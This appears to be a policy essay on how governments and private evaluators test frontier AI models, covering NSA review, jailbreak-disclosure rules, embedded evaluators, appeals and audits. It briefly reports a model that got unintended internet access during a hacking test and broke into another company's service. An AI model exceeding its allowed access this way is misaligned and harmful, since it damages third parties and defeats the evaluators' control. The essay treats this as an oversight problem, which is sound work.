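Requiring testers to sign and date their findings before any policy official sees them would reduce the risk wherever the testers work. Officials who disagreed would write a separate note. An auditor could then compare what the testers found with what the government did. The rule wouldn't stop a manager from hinting at the desired result beforehand, so testers would also need the protection for employees who report a danger.

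### The NSA's double role

The Treasury and CISA help write the benchmark, so the Federation of American Scientists slightly overstates the case when it objects that the NSA both sets and applies the standard. But the NSA's director makes the final decision, and nobody outside the government can check either step.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are run by a university or non-profit mainly for one government department. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for income. An assessor would check each evaluation and pass its findings to the agencies, which would still make the decisions. The arrangement follows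 FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies use them.

The proposed research centres would be largely independent of developers but much less independent of the government. The Pentagon would choose the assessors, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. One of the suggested centres, part of the Institute for Defense Analyses, has also long done research for the NSA. Such a centre could catch a technical error but might hesitate to say that its main customer had been unfair. It would be better for NIST or Congress to choose the assessors.

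An extra step also takes time, and the government has at most 30 days. The assessor could check the benchmark before any model arrives and observe the tests as they run. It would need perhaps two days at the end to write down whether it agreed.

The NSA's own hacking creates a further conflict of interest. During a review, the NSA might find a jailbreak that also works on a model used by a foreign spy agency. If the NSA tells the American developer, the fix may become known and the foreign developer may copy it, but keeping quiet would leave American users exposed.

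Governments have faced this choice with software flaws for years. In 2017, hackers published a tool for breaking into Windows that experts widely attributed to the NSA. Weeks later, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. That November, the White House published the rules of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which American agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw. It works roughly as follows:

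1. An agency that finds or buys knowledge of an unpublished flaw submits it to the process.
2. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it.
3. Those agencies weigh how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence.
4. They try to agree, and a board from about ten departments and agencies votes if they can't.
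5. If they choose disclosure, the government aims to tell the software's maker within seven working days.

A similar process for jailbreaks would give the Commerce and Treasury departments a say before the NSA kept one secret. By default, the developer should hear about a jailbreak of its own model immediately, because it lent the model to the government to learn about such jailbreaks. Any exception should expire after a fixed time unless the board renews it.

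The software process also has weaknesses to avoid. The NSA runs its secretariat, and agencies can withhold a flaw from the process if they learned of it under a confidentiality agreement. Nearly everything the NSA learned from a submitted model might fall under such an agreement, so the testing agreement would have to rule out that exception. Public reporting is also thin: the US intelligence director's office reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but not how many they kept secret, so outsiders can't tell what share they disclosed.

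### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have recently gained access similar to a government reviewer's, and some have better rights to publish than a government reviewer has. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

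| | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Less than METR's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic can't veto a report | More limited | Yes, independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Terms vary | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
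| Delay | No general right announced | Terms vary | OpenAI can request one |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their access is comparable, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR can only publish, and Anthropic can decide not to renew the arrangement.

A company with the power to redact could accept a critical report but remove the one figure that showed how bad a problem was. Each redaction should leave a visible gap with a short reason, such as "working exploit" or "personal data", and the evaluator should be free to say that it disagreed. Requested delays need a maximum length for similar reasons. The EU's code of practice normally allows 30 business days for the evaluators it covers, and that would be a sensible limit here too.

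Private testers can also cause harm. Nolan describes how a mistake by the testing company Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 unintended internet access during a hacking test. The model found a flaw in another company's service, broke in and made changes. A private evaluator should have to report such incidents on the same terms as a developer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that joined, and assign an auditor to each job. The proposal responds partly to recent Supreme Court decisions that its authors expect to erode the independence and expertise of federal agencies. If that happens, a president may find it harder to influence private auditors under government supervision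 than the government's own testers.

Neutral assignment would remove an auditor's fear of losing a customer. However, a company could avoid a strict auditor by not joining, and a president who could influence an agency might also influence the clearinghouse. Few groups are available to assign, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a neutral draw might often select the auditor the company would have picked anyway.

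### Remedies when a reviewer is wrong

Written reasons come first, because nobody can challenge a decision without knowing its basis. Along with the one-page summary of the finding and the evidence, officials should tell the developer which legal power they are using and what would end the restriction. They can publish a version for the public within a few days. If the evidence is classified, they can show it to an employee of the developer with security clearance and give everyone else a summary.

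An appeal has to be fast and independent to be useful. Commerce Department rules generally let a company ask the undersecretary for export controls to reconsider a decision, but the undersecretary in June, Jeffrey Kessler, had joined some of the talks before the directive. A three-member panel would be better. All its members would have security clearance, at least two would be technical experts, and none would come from the office that made the decision. The panel would decide within 72 hours whether a restriction should continue, and within ten working days whether it was justified. A panel that met on 15 June could have ordered the comparison with other models that Anthropic did not publish until 30 June.

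Courts are slower and have limited power in this area. American judges can normally overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, but Congress has exempted export controls from most of that review. A company can still argue that officials violated the constitution or exceeded their legal authority. But events can make a lawsuit irrelevant before it is decided, as happened with Legion LegalTech's, and if officials make only an informal request, as they did to OpenAI, there may be no decision for a judge to review.

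Appeals also correct only wrongful restrictions, because a developer has no reason to contest a decision that wrongly clears its model, and the people put at risk by a careless review don't know it was careless. Auditors should therefore look for wrongful clearances.

An auditor could have a second team repeat part of the testing for a sample of finished reviews. It could also give the office's testers a model with a deliberately hidden dangerous ability and see whether they find it. If they found it in four of five such models, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate would run from about 28% to over 99%. If they found it in 16 of 20, the interval would narrow to between 56% and 94%. An office would need several years of these exercises to measure its competence well, but a single failure could immediately reveal a gap in its methods.

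Twice a year, the office could give a congressional committee the information that the public can't see, including its full figures, the auditor's findings, and every informal request that officials made to a developer. Committee members could also question the testers in private. In 2026, by contrast, Budd and the four House members who wrote about Fable 5 had to rely mainly on news reports and the companies' public statements.

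A voluntary scheme can provide some of these remedies by agreement.

| Remedy | What a testing agreement can promise | What it can't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | A prompt explanation to the developer | Reasons for customers and excluded companies |
| Fast appeal | A panel whose decisions the testing office accepts | Power over departments that didn't sign, such as Commerce |
| Court review | A claim if the government leaks a model or breaks the terms | Wider review of export orders |
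| Audit | Access to the developer's records | Protection for an auditor whom officials want to dismiss |
| Reports to the legislature | The developer's consent to share results | A duty that the next administration can't cancel |

The president could fill some gaps with an executive order binding every department, though a later president could revoke it. A larger problem is that an agreement protects only the parties that sign it, so a small developer that never saw the framework, or a hospital that lost access to a model, has no agreement to enforce.

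In theory, an unhappy developer can also leave a voluntary scheme, but a legal analysis on Mondaq casts doubt on this remedy because a company that stayed out would risk damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. After June, it would also have to consider the export controls. When leaving is that risky, participants need nearly the same protection as they would under a compulsory scheme.

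Only Congress can provide all of it. The FRONTIER Act would place oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, told Nolan's readers that AI governance belongs where it "can be seen and questioned", outside the national security agencies. A civilian agency would probably publish more than the NSA, but CAISI, which is also civilian, stopped publishing when told to. The law would therefore need to specify what the agency must publish and when.

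Congress can also use powers it already has. In July, the White House launched the executive order's clearinghouse for software flaws under the name GOLD EAGLE. It relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but the protection lapses unless Congress renews it. When Protect Democracy sued, the protection was due to expire on 30 September, and the Senate had voted to extend it to 11 December. A senior official admitted that the project would be "fundamentally challenged" without it, yet the administration hadn't published the terms for companies taking part. Congress could refuse a longer extension until the administration published them.
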